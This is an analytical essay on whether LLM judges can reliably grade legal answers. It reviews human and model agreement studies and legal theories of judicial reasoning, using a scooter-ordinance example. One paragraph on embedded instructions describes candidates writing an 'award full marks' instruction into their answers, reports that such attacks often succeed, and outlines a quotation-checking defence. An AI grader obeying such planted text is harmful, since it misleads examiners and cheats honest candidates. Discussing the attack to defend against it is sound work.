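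We cannot infer from these results how a model from late 2026 would perform, because Purushothama and colleagues deliberately chose models with little training beyond the basic stages, including GPT-2. Still, their method would be a useful check on any LLM judge. A criterion such as "gives 'vehicle' its ordinary meaning" requires the judge to decide what that meaning is. A grader could reword the criterion several ways and see whether the marks change before relying on them.

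### What a grader may fairly demand

Graders can check whether an answer uses an apt canon, states it correctly, and responds to the opposing canon, all without settling the dispute over Llewellyn.

A canon is apt if the text has the feature the canon addresses. *Ejusdem generis* suits the park ordinance because a general word follows a list, but *expressio unius* does not, because "or other vehicle" shows that the list is open. A candidate who argued that the ordinance permits scooters because it names cars and motorcycles would be ignoring that phrase. The grader can fairly mark this as a mistake, whichever side the candidate supports.

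The grader can check the statement of a canon, including its conditions, against a standard account. "Courts read penal laws in favour of the accused" misstates lenity because it omits the condition that the law must be ambiguous. A candidate who wrote this would have skipped showing that any doubt remains about the scooter.

The reply to the other side takes more judgement. For the courier, it could look like this:

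> "Other vehicle" follows "car" and "motorcycle", both machines that need a licence and a road. A court should limit the general words to machines of that kind, and a slow scooter is not one. The city may answer that general words must add something to a list, but on this reading they still add trucks and buses. The city may also say that people call a scooter a vehicle. Some do, but in its widest sense the word would also cover prams, which the city cannot have meant to ban.

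A candidate for the city could do equally well by arguing that the common features of cars and motorcycles are motors and passengers, and that people on foot need protection from any machine with both. A federal grader has no rule of method for deciding which of these answers wins. But an answer that cites *ejusdem generis* without mentioning the ordinary meaning of "vehicle" should lose marks for omitting the other side's best point.

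A rubric should not award a point for every canon cited. William Eskridge, a scholar of statutory interpretation, has estimated that a difficult case may have as many as twelve to fifteen relevant canons supporting different outcomes. A model could name them all and still not explain why any of them should decide whether the courier pays.

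## How far written standards determine a grade

Lawyers agree that a court must follow or distinguish a binding precedent. To grade an opinion on the scooter case by this convention, someone has to turn it into criteria for that case, give each criterion points, and decide whether the opinion meets each one. Two graders who accept the convention can make these choices differently and give the same opinion different grades.

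### From a convention to a number

| Step | In the scooter case | What someone has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| General standard | A lawyer must follow or distinguish a relevant precedent | Which conventions the task tests |
| Criteria for the task | The answer explains why the wheelchair ruling does or does not protect the courier | Which differences between the cases matter |
| Points | 60 for the meaning of "vehicle", 40 for the wheelchair ruling | How much each part is worth |
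| Verdict on each criterion | The answer analyses "vehicle" well but says of the ruling only that "a wheelchair is different" | Whether that counts as an explanation |
| Total and grade | 60 out of 100 | What total earns a pass |

The choice of points can decide which of two candidates scores higher. Suppose one candidate analyses "vehicle" well but ignores the wheelchair ruling, and another does the reverse. With the points above, the first gets 60 and the second 40. If the grader swaps the weights, the second candidate scores higher, even though nobody has changed their mind about the law or either answer.

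Nagl, in the October 2026 review of legal grading, reports that graders agree more on yes-or-no criteria than on finer scales, though partly because a yes or no discards information. For example, "A wheelchair is different" only begins an argument, but a grader with two options has to count it as a complete argument or as no argument at all.

Only adding up the points is mechanical, and Nagl recommends leaving it to ordinary code because language models make mistakes in addition. Turning the total into a grade requires judgement. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has held that examiners may not set a rigid pass standard without regard to average results. In a case about the tax adviser exam, the Federal Fiscal Court treated a point scheme as an aid that the examiner may depart from.

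Some mistakes are so serious that they should fail a script on their own, and examiners disagree about which ones. Nagl describes a Polish test based on the exam for the board that hears public-procurement appeals. An LLM judge given the exam committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis scored three model-written judgments 85 to 90 out of 100. The committee gave them 8 to 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors. A sum of points cannot reflect an error that outweighs everything else unless the rubric has a rule for it. Nobody has tested whether such a rule would have caught these errors.

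### How much human graders disagree

Klein and Hart (1968), in *The Nature of Essay Grades in Law School*, put the same one-hour contracts question into the final exams of 16 US law schools. Professors, 17 of them according to Nagl, then graded the same 80 answers on a five-point scale without a scoring guide. A single professor's grades had a reliability of .58, where 1 means perfect agreement among graders, while the average of all the professors' grades had a reliability of .96.

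Averages are more reliable because individual quirks cancel out. If one grader has reliability r, the average of k graders has reliability

kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r).

When the correlation between individual graders is .58, the average of two graders' scores has a reliability of .73, rising to .81 with three graders and .96 with 17. A developer who reports that an LLM judge is as reliable as human graders therefore needs to say how many. Klein and Hart considered .58 high agreement, whereas Nagl cites it as a sign of disagreement. Both descriptions are fair, because the professors mostly recognised the same answers as good, but a student's grade still depended a good deal on who read the script.

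German graders have shown similar disagreement. In an experiment that Nagl reports, 15 or 16 people marked each of 15 scripts from a mock exam for beginners, with the model solution but no point scheme. On the German scale from 0 to 18, the highest and lowest marks for a script were 6.47 points apart on average. A pass requires 4 points, so a gap of that size can separate a fail from a respectable grade. Two graders picked at random would differ less, by about two points if the marks were roughly normally distributed.

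A written point scheme narrows the spread between graders' marks. On another German mock exam, marks were 5.25 points apart without a scheme and 2.94 points apart with one. Nagl adds that graders using the same rubric still differ in severity and interpret the same criteria differently.

### What a rubric for the task adds

Nagl concludes that a task-specific rubric does more than anything else to align LLM judges with human graders. The German evidence comes mainly from *GradeLegal* (Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026), which tested 27 models on 87 student solutions that human graders had already marked. Sixteen came from a five-hour mock exam in public law about a city's ban on feeding pigeons. The other 71 were take-home solutions in criminal law and were, on average, more than four times as long.

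Each model graded every solution three times under each of four conditions: with basic instructions only, with a rubric, with a sample solution, and with both. The team measured agreement by quadratic weighted kappa,

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ chance disagreement),

where disagreement is the average squared difference between the model's grade and the human's. Chance disagreement is what the same grades would produce if someone paired them at random. Squaring makes an error of four points count 16 times as much as an error of one.

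| Model and subject | Instructions only | Rubric | Sample solution | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, public law | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5, criminal law | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, public law | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, criminal law | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.1, public law | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.1, criminal law | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

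The rubric helped GPT-5 and Gemini more than the sample solution did, although the sample solution contains more law. Zubaer and colleagues suggest that the rubric shows how legal quality translates into points, which the sample solution does not. If so, much of the rubric's benefit comes from showing the model how one examiner weighs the parts of an answer. GPT-5.1, however, agreed less with the human graders when it had more information.

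GPT-5's agreement score of 0.91 equals the score between the instructor and human assistants who used the same rubric. The team calls the result preliminary because it covers only 16 scripts. Grades can agree closely on this measure and still include errors that would matter to a student. In the same condition, GPT-5's grade differed from the human grade by two or more points in a third of public-law gradings and in 58% of criminal-law gradings, where research assistants had set the human grades.

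The lower figure for criminal law may mean that GPT-5 graded those solutions badly or that they are hard for anyone to grade. No figure for human agreement on them is available for comparison. A legal expert also wrote the criminal-law rubric after the fact, so it may not match the weights the instructor had in mind.

American results are similar. *Grading Machines* (Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM grades with professors' grades on final exams in four subjects at leading US law schools. By Nagl's summary, the study covered 205 student scripts. GPT-5's grades correlated with the professors' at .66 to .80 without a rubric and at .78 to .93 with a detailed one. Having GPT-5 score each rubric element separately brought no further gain.

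A correlation shows whether two graders rank students alike. A model that gave every student three points too many could still have a perfect correlation with the professor, but it would pass students who should fail. For one question, the researchers also had a second human grading. The two human gradings were closer to each other than to the model's, though the difference was not statistically clear. The researchers also examined the largest discrepancies on the exams and found mistakes by both the professor and the model.

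Eric Posner, one of the researchers, says in the University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?* that an exam probably has "a distribution of reasonable grades" rather than a single correct one. On that view, a detailed rubric specifies one professor's position in that distribution, and a model that closely follows the rubric reproduces that professor's choices. Posner accepts that this has a drawback when a student makes an unexpected argument.

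Nagl, who develops rubric-based graders, acknowledges that this may bias the review in their favour, but the review also includes the best evidence against them. Practising attorneys graded answers to 30 legal tasks, which experimenters had used a model to write at three levels of quality. When the attorneys compared answers in pairs, their choices closely matched the intended order, with a rank correlation of .91. When they scored answers with a rubric, the correlation was only .15. GPT-5.4 also matched the intended order better when comparing pairs (.38) than when using a rubric (.20).

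The experimenters had made the answers better or worse in every respect at once, which suits an overall comparison. With real answers to the scooter case, one might be stronger on the meaning of "vehicle" and another on the precedent. A grader who drops the rubric may rank answers better, but can no longer point to the convention that an answer failed to follow, so the losing candidate has no stated reason to contest.

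### Length, style and embedded instructions

In the 1968 data, an answer's length correlated .56 with its average grade, and its handwriting quality correlated .25. Two people without legal training also graded the answers, and their average correlated .63 with the professors' average. At the reliability Klein and Hart found, a single professor's grades would correlate roughly .75 with the average of the others, so the laypeople's correlation was not much lower. Length and the student's law school admission test score, which can both be obtained without reading the answer, together correlated .68 with the average grade.

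This does not prove that professors rewarded length for its own sake, because students who notice more issues tend to write more. But it does mean a grader can agree fairly well with experts without assessing the legal argument. An LLM judge whose marks correlate with a professor's at .7 may be assessing the argument or responding to features that good answers usually have.

Linn, Klein and Hart (1970), in *The Nature and Correlates of Law School Essay Grades*, found that writers of high-scoring answers concentrated on major issues, argued both sides while pushing for a conclusion, and used more legal jargon. Most lawyers would call the first two good legal argument. Jargon can state a rule precisely or decorate an answer that has no analysis, and a correlation between jargon and grades does not distinguish the two.

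Nagl reports that LLM judges tend to favour long answers too, although the evidence comes from outside law. On LegalReasonBench, longer drafts by the same model scored slightly higher on average, but they may have contained more good analysis.

A grader's developers could settle the matter by changing one feature of an answer at a time, as Nagl proposes. Padding the reasoned scooter answer with repetition should not raise its mark, and rewording it without changing the argument should not affect the mark. Deleting the sentence about leaving the scooter at the gate should lower the mark, because the distinction between the courier and the wheelchair user depends on that sentence. Adding an invented precedent should earn no credit.

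Candidates may also try to manipulate an LLM judge by writing an instruction to award full marks into the answer. Nagl cites tests of rubric-based automatic graders in which such attacks succeeded 56.9% of the time on average. One defence is to require the judge to quote the passage that earns each point and have a program check that the passage exists. This catches invented evidence, but it doesn't show whether the judge understood the passage, since a candidate may state a rule only to reject it.

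### The Thai bar exam

In Thailand, bar examiners grade essays on both the result and the quality of the reasoning, under an official regulation with eight tiers. Each tier has a range of marks out of 10.

| Reasoning | Final answer matches the official one | Final answer differs |
|---|---|---|
| Unusable | 0–1 | 0 |
| Somewhat acceptable | 2–5 | 1–2 |
| Acceptable | 5–6 | No tier |
| Good | 7–8 | 2–4 |
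| Very good | 9–10 | No tier |

A wrong answer with good reasoning earns at least 2 marks, while a right answer with unusable reasoning earns at most 1. This makes sense if the exam tests whether candidates can justify a legal conclusion. Many questions have only two possible results, so a candidate who guesses will often be right. A candidate who reasons well but goes wrong at one point has shown most of that skill. The result still matters, because a wrong answer earns at most 4 marks and a pass requires roughly half marks.

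*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn et al., 2026) tested how consistently graders apply this regulation. Three trained examiners wrote three questions on partnership and company law, along with official answers. Forty-two law students and practitioners preparing for the bar answered the questions, as did eight LLMs. The examiners did not know that some of the candidates were LLMs. The LLMs averaged 13.1 marks out of 30 and the humans 12.0.

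All three examiners and 26 LLM judges then graded the same 15 answers. Every grader had the question, the regulation, the official answer and the candidate's answer. The researchers deliberately held no meeting beforehand to align the examiners' standards.

Krippendorff's alpha, the measure of agreement used here, is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance and negative for agreement worse than chance. Across the 15 answers, alpha was 0.36 for the examiners and 0.77 for three leading LLM judges. Almost all of the difference came from the five answers to one question, where alpha was −0.34 for the examiners and 0.68 for the judges. On the ten answers to the other two questions, it was 0.75 for both groups.

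#### The missing provision

In that question, a company had replaced its directors and registered the change, but the government had not yet published it in the Royal Gazette. Two former directors bought 20 refrigerators in the company's name and kept them. According to the official answer, the seller can demand payment from the company, because section 1023/1 of the Civil and Commercial Code protects people who deal in good faith with directors who lack authority. In a second part, the new directors bought refrigerators, and the company had to honour the contract.

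Three candidates reached the right results but, by the researchers' account, did not name section 1023/1. The regulation has no rule for a correct answer that omits the decisive provision. Examiner A gave these answers very low marks, while B and C gave them fairly high ones.

| Answer | A | B | C | Claude 4.6 Opus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
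| Second | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| Third | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

Examiner A wrote that the first answer did not state the good-faith exception, but Examiner B thought the exception was implicit in the reasoning. Without these three answers, the examiners' agreement rises to 0.73, close to the judges' 0.79.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues conclude that graders agree where the regulation settles the mark and disagree where it does not. The pattern is real, but the regulation's wording cannot fully explain it. The regulation never defines "good" or "acceptable" reasoning, so the examiners must have relied on their shared training and the official answers even when they agreed. A further test with the three leading judges supports this. Agreement among them fell from 0.77 to 0.57 without the regulation and to 0.47 without the official answer, so the answer to the particular question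 helped more than the general standard.

The researchers treat A's reading and the majority's as equally legitimate, which is debatable. The regulation requires examiners to score each issue separately, and the official answer gives five marks to each part of the question. Section 1023/1 matters only to the first part, so omitting it hardly justifies A's total of 1 out of 10 for the first answer, unless A also rejected the reasoning in the second part.

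The graders sometimes disagreed about what the candidate had written, as well as about the standard. A criticised the second answer for not addressing the difference between registering and publishing the change. Claude gave the same answer credit for relying on section 1023/1, but according to Gemini, the candidate had not named that section.

#### The judges and the minority reading

Of the 26 LLM judges, 22 gave the three disputed answers an average of 5 or more, in or near the range of B and C. Three other judges gave averages between 4.5 and 4.8. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to A, averaging 2.3, but it gave one of the answers 5.5, so no judge consistently reproduced A's reading.

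Some judges departed from the regulation in other ways. GPT-5.4 Mini gave the disputed answers 7.5 or 8. It wrote that the reasoning was wrong or incomplete, but assigned the tier for good reasoning because the conclusion was right. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave all 15 answers either 3.5 or 7.5.

One examiner's dissent on three answers is too little evidence to show that LLM judges generally miss minority views, but it illustrates a problem with how developers choose judges. Developers who pick the judge that agrees best with the average of a human panel will tend to reject any judge that shares a dissenter's view, even when the dissenter has a good argument. High agreement among the remaining judges would then be weak evidence that the standard has only one reasonable reading.

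### Defensible alternatives and follow-on errors

Under the Thai regulation, examiners compare every result with an official answer, so a candidate who argues well for a different result gets at most 4. German examination law instead forbids examiners to mark a defensible, consistently argued solution as wrong. The Federal Constitutional Court recognised this protection in 1991 because exams that control entry to a profession restrict the freedom to choose an occupation. As Nagl explains, courts fully review whether an examiner wrongly rejected a defensible answer. They defer much more to the examiner's view of how persuasive or well organised the answer was.

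An examiner also may not count an error twice by penalising a follow-on error, which is a step that is wrong only because of an earlier decision by the candidate. The examiner decides how heavily to weigh the original mistake.

Both rules are hard to fit into a list of points. Suppose a rubric for the scooter case gives 4 points for the meaning of "vehicle" and 6 for the wheelchair ruling. If a candidate argues well that the scooter is not a vehicle, the courier has already won and the ruling no longer matters. A grader who marks this answer out of 10 can give a defensible solution no more than 4 points, while one who marks it out of 4 can give full marks for less work. Nagl advises examiners to decide in advance what an equally good performance would look like on each path, and to personally review any path that nobody foresaw.

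Some German exams avoid the difficulty by asking for an auxiliary opinion, in which the candidate discusses the issues the main solution did not reach. The candidate would then have to discuss the wheelchair ruling too, and could earn the other 6 points.

Suppose the candidate reaches the same result by misquoting the ordinance as a ban on "fast vehicles". The first step is wrong, and the examiner can deduct points for it. But the candidate left out the wheelchair ruling only because of that step, so deducting points for the omission too would count the same error twice. The candidate would still lose points for a separate mistake, such as getting the facts of the case wrong. A grader therefore has to record whether a step is missing and, if so, why.

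Nagl's review, which covers work up to October 12, 2026, found no tests of whether automatic graders of legal answers avoid punishing an error twice or accept defensible alternatives. BenGER's judge is told not to punish an error twice, but nobody has checked whether it follows the instruction. Its marks differed from those of human graders most often on presentation and on results that candidates had reached by a different route from the reference solution. This suggests that the judge may have trouble with defensible alternatives, though the comparison was not a controlled test. The Thai study did not test either rule, because it concerned a dispute between graders of the same answers.

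The reasoned scooter answer could be used to test both rules. To test the first, a lawyer would rewrite the answer to argue equally well that the scooter is not a vehicle, then check that the grader still gave it the credit the examiner had set for that path. To test the second, the lawyer would insert the false rule about fast vehicles, make the later steps consistent with it, and check that the grader deducted points only once. The lawyer would then add an unrelated mistake to a later step and check that the grader also deducted points for that.

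## What legal theorists say the conventions govern

Legal theorists have argued for more than a century about what lawyers' conventions govern. Some think the conventions lead a judge to a result, while others think they mainly shape the opinion the judge writes after reaching the result in some other way. If the second group is right, a grader who gives full marks to an opinion on the scooter case has learned little about how the writer decided that the courier must pay.

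### Formalism and realism

Formalists hold that judges reach the answer by applying the conventions to the legal sources. *Legal Realism and Legal Reality* (Etchemendy, 2021) describes the orthodox view that Langdell and Joseph Henry Beale, another Harvard professor, helped make famous. On this view, judges do not make law, the law has no gaps, and judges can answer legal questions by legal inquiry alone. In the scooter case, the judge would look up the ordinance and the wheelchair ruling, work out what "vehicle" means, and apply that meaning to the scooter. Anyone who did this correctly would get the same answer, and the opinion would record the steps.

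A careful formalist accepts that finding and interpreting sources takes skill, but holds that a judge who does it properly will be left with one answer. Critics often attack a cruder version of formalism, in which judging is mechanical deduction. Hardly anyone defends that version now, and historians dispute how many judges ever did.

But logic works with any premises. Oliver Wendell Holmes, the American judge who inspired many of formalism's critics, wrote that "you can give any conclusion a logical form" (quoted in Anderson (1992), *"Discovery" in Judicial Decision-Making*). The courier must pay if a vehicle is any machine with a motor, but need not pay if a vehicle is a machine that needs a licence and a road. Both deductions are valid, so the formalist has to show that the sources settle which definition is right.

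The American legal realists of the 1920s and 1930s doubted that legal reasoning conventions usually govern how judges reach their decisions. One of them, a federal trial judge in Texas, described his own practice in *The Judgment Intuitive* (Hutcheson, 1929). He recalls leaving university with a "slot machine mind", expecting to drop the facts of each case into the right legal compartment. After eleven years on the bench, he reported that he decided plain cases by rule of thumb. In a hard case, he studied all the material, brooded over it and waited for a hunch, and only then looked for legal categories to support the result. He called the written opinion the "apologia" for the decision.

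In one patent case, the lawyers disagreed about whether a device was an invention or just a mechanical improvement. Judge Hutcheson announced from the bench that he would wait for a hunch, had one in favour of invention, and wrote an opinion supporting it. Both sides accepted the result, with one lawyer admiring the hunch and the other the logic.

Jerome Frank generalised the claim in *Law and the Modern Mind*. He argued that people usually begin with a vague conclusion and look for premises to support it. If they find none, they drop the conclusion, unless they are "arbitrary or mad". Anderson emphasises this last step because critics tend to leave it out. Frank thought that legal rules help produce a judge's hunches, along with the judge's politics, morals and personality, and that judges also use rules to check their hunches. Hutcheson similarly wrote that a judge cannot quite invent a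 category and will feel uncomfortable without one that seems to fit. So neither thought that judges decide however they please. Ralli (2025) goes further in *Skilful legal judgment and varieties of intuition*, treating intuition as a skill that repeatedly points a good judge to the correct path.

The realists relied mostly on judges' reports about themselves, and Hutcheson gives a reason to distrust such reports. He writes that once the hunch has come and the judge has decided, the way there "becomes wholly lost to view". Hutcheson was therefore badly placed to know where his own hunches came from. He had spent 29 years as a lawyer and judge, and that practice may have trained his hunches. If so, the conventions did govern his decisions, though not as the sequence of steps in his opinions.

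### Finding a decision and justifying it

Richard Wasserstrom tried to settle the quarrel between realists and formalists in *The Judicial Decision* (1961). Suppose a scientist announces a vaccine against cancer and explains that he wrote 1,000 chemical formulas on slips of paper, put them in a hat and drew one out. The method is ridiculous, but the vaccine may still work. Wasserstrom called finding the vaccine "discovery" and testing it "justification". The realists had described how judges discover decisions and the formalists how judges justify them, so both could be right.

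The distinction suits graders, who see only the written reasons. If Wasserstrom is right, they don't need to know whether the writer began with the conclusion. Joseph Raz's theory of rules supports the same view, as Silveira (2014) explains in *Discovery and Justification of Judicial Decisions*. For Raz, people need only do what a rule requires, even if the rule played no part in their decision. A driver whose old car cannot reach the speed limit, for example, still conforms to it.

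Zenon Bankowski, another legal theorist, objects that the two processes are not separate. Nobody would call a drug a discovery before it had passed its tests, so testing is part of discovering. Hutcheson's account of deciding ship collision cases supports this, because he tested possible answers while searching for one. The witnesses for each ship swore to incompatible stories, so he replayed the scene in his mind until a hunch suggested an arrangement that worked.

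Silveira proposes dividing each side further into reasons, acts and processes. Reaching a decision and writing it up are different acts, but the same reason can serve in both. The wheelchair ruling might persuade a judge that the courier should go free, and the judge might then cite it in the opinion as the ground for that decision. Reasons that a judge could have written afterwards may still have influenced the decision.

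The comparison with a vaccine also makes legal rulings seem easier to test than they are. Lawyers can test a ruling on the meaning of "vehicle" only with more legal argument, whereas doctors can give a vaccine to patients and see who falls ill.

Some philosophers also care about how a person decides, even if the stated reasons are good. On Silveira's reading, Ronald Dworkin thought that when people disagree deeply about a moral question, we should ask whether the person who decided it did so responsibly. A judge who threw dice and then wrote a good opinion would fail this test. Rabelais's character Bridlegoose, whom Hutcheson quotes with affection, is such a judge.

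### What makes a justification good

Grading a justification requires knowing what a good one contains. In *A Theory of Legal Argumentation*, the German legal philosopher Robert Alexy distinguishes internal justification, which concerns whether the conclusion follows from the premises, from external justification, which concerns whether the writer has defended the premises.

The case against the courier can be set out like this:

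1. Anyone who rides a vehicle in a park must pay a fine.
2. Any machine that has a motor and carries a person is a vehicle.
3. The courier rode a scooter in a park, and the scooter has a motor and carries a person.
4. The courier must therefore pay.

Step 4 follows from the other steps, so the argument is internally justified. The bare answer in the earlier comparison left out step 2, without which the conclusion does not follow. The wrong-rule answer was internally justified, but its premise that the ordinance bans "fast vehicles" was false.

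The external question is mostly about step 2, since a lawyer can look up the ordinance and nobody disputes the facts. Alexy allows several kinds of support for a premise, including interpretation of the statute, precedent, legal scholarship and general moral or practical argument. Step 2 as written needs more support than it has. It would also make a motorised wheelchair a vehicle, which is hard to reconcile with the appeal court's decision to let off the wheelchair's user.

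Neil MacCormick's *Legal Reasoning and Legal Theory* (1978) gives a way to test such a premise. MacCormick calls the deduction from a valid rule and proven facts "first-order justification". Because rival rulings can both support valid deductions, a judge also needs "second-order justification" to choose between them. As Anderson describes it, each ruling must be universal, covering every case of the same kind, and must pass two tests. It must make sense in the legal system, by being consistent and coherent with existing law, and in the world, by having acceptable consequences.

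| Possible ruling | Does it fit the wheelchair decision? | What else would follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Any machine that has a motor and carries a person is a vehicle | No | The city could fine wheelchair users |
| The same, unless the user needs the machine to get about | Yes | Couriers must walk or go round the park |
| Only machines that need a licence and a road are vehicles | Yes | Anyone may drive a go-kart through the park |
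| Slow machines are not vehicles | Yes | Couriers may ride through crowds |

The first ruling fails the test of fit, and the go-kart counts heavily against the third. The second and fourth remain, but they give opposite results for the courier, so the judge has to choose between them by weighing the safety of people on foot against the convenience of crossing the park.

MacCormick compared this testing to science, but the comparison is weakest here, because a judge has to decide whether what happens is acceptable and an experiment only shows what happens. Anderson adds that MacCormick wanted to keep judges' discretion within democratic limits, and asks whether this aim shaped what he presented as a description of their reasoning. Alexy accepts that people who follow all the rules of rational argument can still reach incompatible answers.

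So graders may still disagree under either account, but the accounts do show that a grader can give separate marks for whether the conclusion follows and for how well step 2 is defended. A program could check whether the conclusion follows once somebody has written the argument out in steps. Judging the defence of step 2 requires a lawyer, or at least a grader who knows about the wheelchair.

### How often the law leaves the answer open

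The philosopher Brian Leiter has rebuilt the realists' case so that it no longer depends on what judges recall of their hunches. His *Legal Indeterminacy* (1995) begins by defining the class of legal reasons. This class includes the legitimate sources of law, such as statutes and court decisions, and the legitimate ways of interpreting them to produce rules. It also includes the ways judges may characterise facts and reason from rules and facts to a decision. The law is indeterminate in a case if all these reasons together fail to justify a single outcome.

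According to Leiter (2009), most realists believed that judges could properly decide most of the cases that reach appeal courts either way. This is because judges may use equally proper methods that conflict, such as Llewellyn's opposing canons. The legal reasons then cannot fully explain the judge's choice, so something else must have contributed. In the scooter case, it might be sympathy for people who deliver food or a childhood memory of a collision.

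In the 1980s the critical legal studies movement went further. Solum (1987), in *On the Indeterminacy Crisis*, summarizes its claim as being that existing legal doctrine lets a judge justify any result in any case. Solum replies that a rule can constrain outcomes even if people disagree about what justifies it. Some residents may support the park ban for safety and others for quiet, but both groups will agree that it covers a pickup truck. He concedes that if judges use the justification to interpret the rule, people who disagree about the justification will also disagree about what the rule means. This happens with the scooter, which threatens safety more than quiet.

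Most cases are more like the pickup truck case, in which the driver pays the fine and no sensible lawyer would appeal. Appeal courts mostly hear disputes in which each side thought it had a chance, so their cases make the law look more uncertain than it is. Leiter's claim concerns only those disputes, and it is compatible with a great deal of settled law.

Even in the scooter case, the law rules out far more outcomes than it allows. A judge cannot fine the courier because the scooter is red, or order the city to buy the courier a bicycle. Legal theorists call the law "underdeterminate" when it excludes many outcomes but allows more than one. A grader can therefore confidently fail many answers but may still have to pass two that reach different conclusions.

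It is hard to show that a particular case is open, because someone may find a better argument for one side. Martínez's readers, for example, mostly agreed about disputed wording that a judge had called plain. The choice of cases also affects what a benchmark measures. A test with only definite answers, like LegalBench, makes the law look more settled than it is, while a test drawn entirely from appeals would make it look less settled.

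### Whether an AI judge needs legal reasons

In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), the law professor Eugene Volokh applies something like Wasserstrom's view to machines. He argues that we should evaluate an AI judge by its opinions and ignore how it produced them. He proposes a contest in which a program and, say, ten average human judges each write opinions in the same ten cases, and a panel of experts reads them all without knowing which are the program's. If the program's opinions persuade the panel at least as often as the average human's do, the program is good enough to replace the human.

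Volokh also describes how such a program could choose a result. Let R be the set of possible results in a case, M(r) the most persuasive opinion the program can write for result r, and P(o) the persuasiveness of an opinion o. The program picks the result r in R for which

P(M(r))

is greatest. For the scooter, it would write the best opinion for each side and issue whichever one it rated as more persuasive.

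Critics object that judging means following rules, and that a machine with no commitment to rules cannot follow them. Volokh replies by imagining Judge Hal, which applies programmed rules of law, and Judge Robby, which generates millions of opinions and screens them against the precedents. If Robby's opinions persuade the experts more often than Hal's, Volokh argues, the experts consider Robby's work more consistent with the rules, and we should prefer it. Volokh accepts that the opinion may not show why the program reached its result, but points out that human judges often cannot tell why they reached theirs.

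He chooses persuasion as the test because experts disagree about which legal answers are correct. For questions of fact, such as whether a witness is lying, he would instead use cases in which the truth is known. To pass the persuasion test, an opinion must actually persuade the experts, and their praising it as persuasive isn't enough.

This standard is demanding but has gaps. An expert who read only the opinion for the city might find it convincing, and might have found the opinion for the courier just as convincing. If the law leaves the case open, slightly better rhetoric could decide who pays. Volokh expects retired judges to resist manipulation, but a panel that did not look up the ordinance could still accept an argument about "fast vehicles". After the program passes, nobody reviews each decision, so the contest result is a reliable guide only if later cases resemble those in the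 contest. Volokh also worries that litigants will find glitches in the program and exploit them.

In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) rejects AI judges, even ones that never make a mistake. The paper describes a "syntax monster" in a universe where patterns in existing texts completely determine future texts. The monster studies these patterns and predicts, word for word, what any human judge would write. People appoint it as a judge, and it rules that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings.

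If Tom asks why, the monster can truthfully answer only that certain characters tend to follow certain others, which is not a justification. Social scientists may find that hungry judges give harsher sentences, but a judge who offered hunger as the reason for a sentence would not have justified it. A judge's reason may be bad, but the judge must at least offer it as a justification. Ebrahimi Afrouzi does not object to the monster forecasting markets, because an economist's forecast also rests on correlations, but we expect courts to decide on the right grounds as well as reach the right result.

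Wasserstrom's followers could reply that Tom does receive legal reasons. The monster's opinion contains every reason the human judge would have given, and an appeal court could examine them in the usual way. Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks this is not enough, because the monster did not decide on the basis of those reasons. The disagreement is about whether good reasons are enough for a legal decision or whether somebody must also have acted on them.

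A second reply is that real AI systems may differ from the monster. Ebrahimi Afrouzi stipulates that the monster works only from correlations, then argues that all data-driven AI has the same defect. But a system that learned from correlations might have learned to respond to legal reasons, just as a brain made of cells that respond to electrical signals can. Ebrahimi Afrouzi rightly warns that describing a machine as if it had beliefs does not prove that it has any, and describing a model as a set of correlations likewise does not prove that it has nothing more.

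Even a model that did respond to reasons would need a method of weighing them. Coan and Surden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, argue that people must still choose this method when they give the work to a machine. They propose a "law of conservation of judgment", under which value judgements removed from one stage of interpretation reappear at another, such as the choice of model or the wording of the question.

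To illustrate this, the researchers put the questions from two recent US Supreme Court cases, on abortion and on affirmative action in university admissions, to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The two models gave very similar answers, but the answers depended heavily on the question's framing. Both models also reversed their answers in every case when given standard counterarguments that any first-year law student could make.

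These are old models, and a newer one might keep its answer when challenged. That would not defeat the main argument, because even if a model always read constitutions according to their original meaning, somebody would have chosen that method or trained the model in a way that produced it. The argument is weaker in easy cases, where all the main methods lead to the same result. It also does not show that moving the judgement is pointless. A city that chose one method in advance and applied it to every park user might treat them more equally than a series of judges with different methods would. Coan and Surden accept that models may be better than people at some tasks, and ask only that whoever makes the choice defend it.

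### What each position predicts about grades

These positions differ on the value of a high grade for following the conventions, and most of them imply something researchers could look for.

| Position | What a high grade would show | What would count against the position |
|---|---|---|
| Formalism | The result is probably right | Careful writers with the same sources often reach opposite results |
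| Realism | The writer can defend a result, however it arose | Facts that the law treats as irrelevant never affect hard cases |
| Wasserstrom, MacCormick and Alexy | The reasons support the result | Experts cannot agree on which premises a writer has defended well |
| Leiter | The law permits the result, and perhaps its opposite | In most appeals, experts find the legal reasons on one side clearly better |
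| Volokh | The opinion is good enough to act on | Opinions that persuaded a blind panel often prove to contain serious errors |
| Ebrahimi Afrouzi | Nothing about whether an AI decided for legal reasons | AI systems turn out to decide on the basis of legal reasons |
| Coan and Surden | The answer suits the method that the grader or developer chose | Changing the method makes no difference in contested cases |

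A researcher could test the formalist and realist accounts with variants of the scooter case. In one variant, the courier is supporting a sick child, which has no bearing on the meaning of "vehicle". In another, the appeal court ruled against the wheelchair user. Formalists would expect only the second change to matter. Realists would expect some courts to rule for the courier because of the sick child, and to write opinions that cite the ordinance and the precedent as usual without mentioning the child.

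Wasserstrom's view is compatible with either outcome, since an opinion can justify a result that sympathy suggested. But an opinion justifies only one decision, and someone who wants to let a model decide the next thousand park fines also needs to know what will affect its decisions when nobody reads the opinions.

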